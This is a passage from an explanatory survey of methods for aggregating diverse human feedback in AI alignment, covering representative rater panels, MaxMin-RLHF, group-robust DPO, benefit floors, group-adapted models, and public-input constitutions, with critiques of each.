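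Neither change explains the hard panel's much larger lead over the soft one, because both panels have the same training objective on average. The main experiment used only one panel, so the draw may have been lucky. Repetition may also explain the lead. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the hard-panel model went through its small dataset about 20 times, while those trained on the full pool went through theirs twice. When Sana and colleagues shortened training for the two smallest datasets until the models had changed by similar amounts, the models ranked in the same order, but the hard-panel model still saw each comparison about 12 times. Training on several random panels of 145, with no quotas, would show how much of the gain comes from representativeness.

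Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the United States, though the rest matched Americans in traits such as age and religion. Yet the panel's model scored higher on a constitution written by Americans than the model trained on PRISM's US sample did, which is hard to explain if national values produced the gain.

The researchers themselves chose the population and the seven traits. Politics was not one of the traits, so the panel could lean heavily to one political side. The quotas also applied to one trait at a time, so a panel could have the right number of Muslims and the right number of people over 65 without including a Muslim over 65.

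*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) starts with everyone a system affects. It suggests sampling those people, or letting them elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Small children and animals would need others to speak for them. If a model has users in most countries, the affected population is close to the whole world, and González Barman and colleagues doubt that anyone knows enough about every region to build a panel that represents that population.

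### Protecting the worst-off group

A representative panel gives a small group a small say. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, instead train the model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst:

maximize the lowest average reward of any group − β × divergence from the starting model

The method doesn't require knowing which group each rater belongs to. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats until the assignments settle. During reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest average reward at each step and moves the AI model toward what that group prefers.

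Their argument for the method is a theorem they call an impossibility result. When one reward model learns from pooled ratings, the finished model falls short of the best model for a group by at least

a constant × how distinctive the group's preferences are × (1 − the group's share of the data)

So the shortfall is likely to be largest for small groups with unusual preferences. In a test where GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters, a pooled reward model correctly predicted one group's choices 70 percent of the time when the groups were the same size, and 42 percent of the time when the other group was ten times larger.

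The theorem is less drastic than its name suggests. No single model, including one trained with MaxMin, can be ideal for two groups that want incompatible answers. In one experiment, the majority wanted cheerful movie reviews and the minority wanted short ones. The pooled model wrote long, cheerful reviews, while the MaxMin model wrote short, cheerful ones, which satisfied both groups because their preferences were compatible.

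The larger experiments provide weaker evidence. On one dataset, the MaxMin model beat the original model in 57.5 percent of contests judged by the first group's preferences and 60 percent judged by the second's. The pooled model won 55 and 45 percent when the first group was ten times larger in its training data. But the MaxMin model seems to have been trained on groups of equal size, and the pooled model trained on equal groups won 56 and 52 percent. With only 50 test prompts, the remaining difference could be chance.

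It is also unclear how to tell which group is worst off. Adding 10 points to one group's reward for every answer doesn't change that group's predicted choices, but it can change which group has the lowest average reward.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid this by comparing the groups' training losses. Their version of DPO keeps a weight for each group, raises it when the group's losses are high, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. They report large improvements for the worst-served groups on survey data from several countries. They include each rating's group in the model's input, so it can learn to answer groups differently.

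If the model has no information about group membership, this measure can favor the wrong people. In the earlier example, group A splits 55 to 45 in favor of answer X, and group B prefers Y 90 to 10. Pooling predicted 41.5 percent support for X, which gives A an average loss of 0.72 and B 0.57. Group A looks worse served, mostly because its members disagree with one another and no prediction could bring their loss below 0.69. The method would therefore raise A's weight until predicted support for X reached 50 percent and the two losses were equal, moving the prediction further from the preference that most of B, the minority group, shares.

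Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's benefit relative to choosing between the two answers at random. A developer can then maximize the average benefit while keeping everyone at or above a chosen minimum. They prove that this is the same as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. Setting the minimum as high as possible gives the worst-off person the best achievable result, which is the goal of MaxMin.

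Protecting one group from a small loss can impose a much larger loss on another. If the two groups' reward gaps, 0.20 for A and 2.20 for B, measure how strong each member's preference is, then always giving Y leaves members of A 0.10 points worse off than a random choice would and members of B 1.10 points better off. A floor of zero would force the model to give X and Y equally often, so each member of B would lose 1.10 points to spare each member of A a loss of 0.10. With many questions, the developer can reduce B's loss by having the model give A's preferred answer on those where A's members care more.

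Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the effect of such floors for 2,387 raters in the Community Alignment dataset, whose preferences they summarized with 15 features of the replies. Under ordinary pooling, some people did worse than they would have with random choices. Floors prevented the worst losses, but average benefit fell as the floor rose. Most of this drop came from protecting a small number of people with unusual preferences. The study calculated these results from fitted preferences and did not test trained models. Ramesh and colleagues also acknowledge that putting the worst-served group first can lower average performance, and they explore a compromise between the two aims.

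The size of a group hardly matters under these rules, so the way groups are defined matters a great deal. Ramesh and colleagues need group labels chosen in advance. Chakraborty and colleagues derive the groups from the ratings but fix their number at two. A cluster of raters who all enjoy racist jokes could qualify for protection as easily as a religious minority. González Barman and colleagues would exclude racist and sexist values. They suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a starting point for the limits, though they concede that its interpretation is disputed.

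### Models adapted to their users

Some conflicts disappear if different people can receive different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a simple example. Half of all users get a benefit of 1 from answer X and nothing from Y, and the other half get the reverse. Any mix of answers used for all users produces an average benefit of 0.5, but a model that adapts its answer to the user's group can produce 1.

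A person belongs to many groups, and training a separate model for every combination of groups would leave too few ratings for most combinations. Brodkey and colleagues propose a method that keeps a mix of answers for each group, combines the mixes for all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after the user makes one comparison. The method aims to ensure that, within any group, no single mix would beat the model's answers by much on average.

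They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. They measured distortion, defined here as the average benefit a group would get from its best single mix divided by the average benefit it actually received. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning, which gives everyone the same mix. Choosing a coffee is much simpler than answering open-ended questions, so the result supports the principle more than its use in chat models.

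Small groups remain at a disadvantage because accuracy depends on how many of their members give ratings. Serving a group with 1 percent of users as accurately as one with half of them takes about 50 times as many ratings overall. Group membership also has to predict preferences. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if it doesn't predict them at all, adapting to it can't improve the worst-case guarantee. In PRISM, demographic traits explained little about how individuals used the rating scale, so a model that adapted to religion or age might often give people answers based on stereotypes.

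The developer must specify the groups before training and then know which group each user belongs to. Users could instead state their own preferences, which avoids guessing from demographics but favors people who know what to ask for. Adapting to the user is also the wrong approach for some questions. The safe dose of a medicine does not depend on the user's politics, and a rule about helping people harass others matters most to the potential targets, who aren't the ones using the model. On abortion, adaptation could please users on both sides by telling them what they already believe.

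These methods are mostly research proposals. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says that MaxMin and personalization make the aggregation rule more explicit, but that some of their links to social choice theory are not yet settled practice.

### Public input into written rules

Members of the public can also influence a model by helping write its principles, which an AI grader then applies. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 US adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The sample was broadly representative by age, gender, income and region. According to Sana and colleagues, participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which produced a 75-clause constitution.

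Anthropic trained one research model on the public's principles and another on the company's own. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias and performed about as well on language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it more often reframed the question positively instead of refusing to answer. The exercise had a smaller effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company used it to add a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude 3's constitution.

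In a similar exercise published in August 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. The participants mostly agreed with the document. OpenAI revised some passages where they didn't, and decided for itself which disagreements to act on.

Written rules have an advantage over ratings because people can read them, argue about them and check whether the company adopted them. But the public's influence still depends on how someone merges a thousand statements into 75 clauses, and on how the AI grader interprets words such as "respect" and handles conflicts between clauses. Both companies also chose whom to ask, and Anthropic consulted only Americans, although people elsewhere use Claude.

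González Barman and colleagues propose that a varied panel, rather than a company's engineers, should write the instructions for raters and monitor how raters apply them. They acknowledge that choosing the panel raises the same problems as choosing the raters. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that whoever sets the weights and floors holds the power, but they don't say who that should be. They add that ordinary pooled training already assigns weights through the choice of raters, and nobody has to defend those weights.
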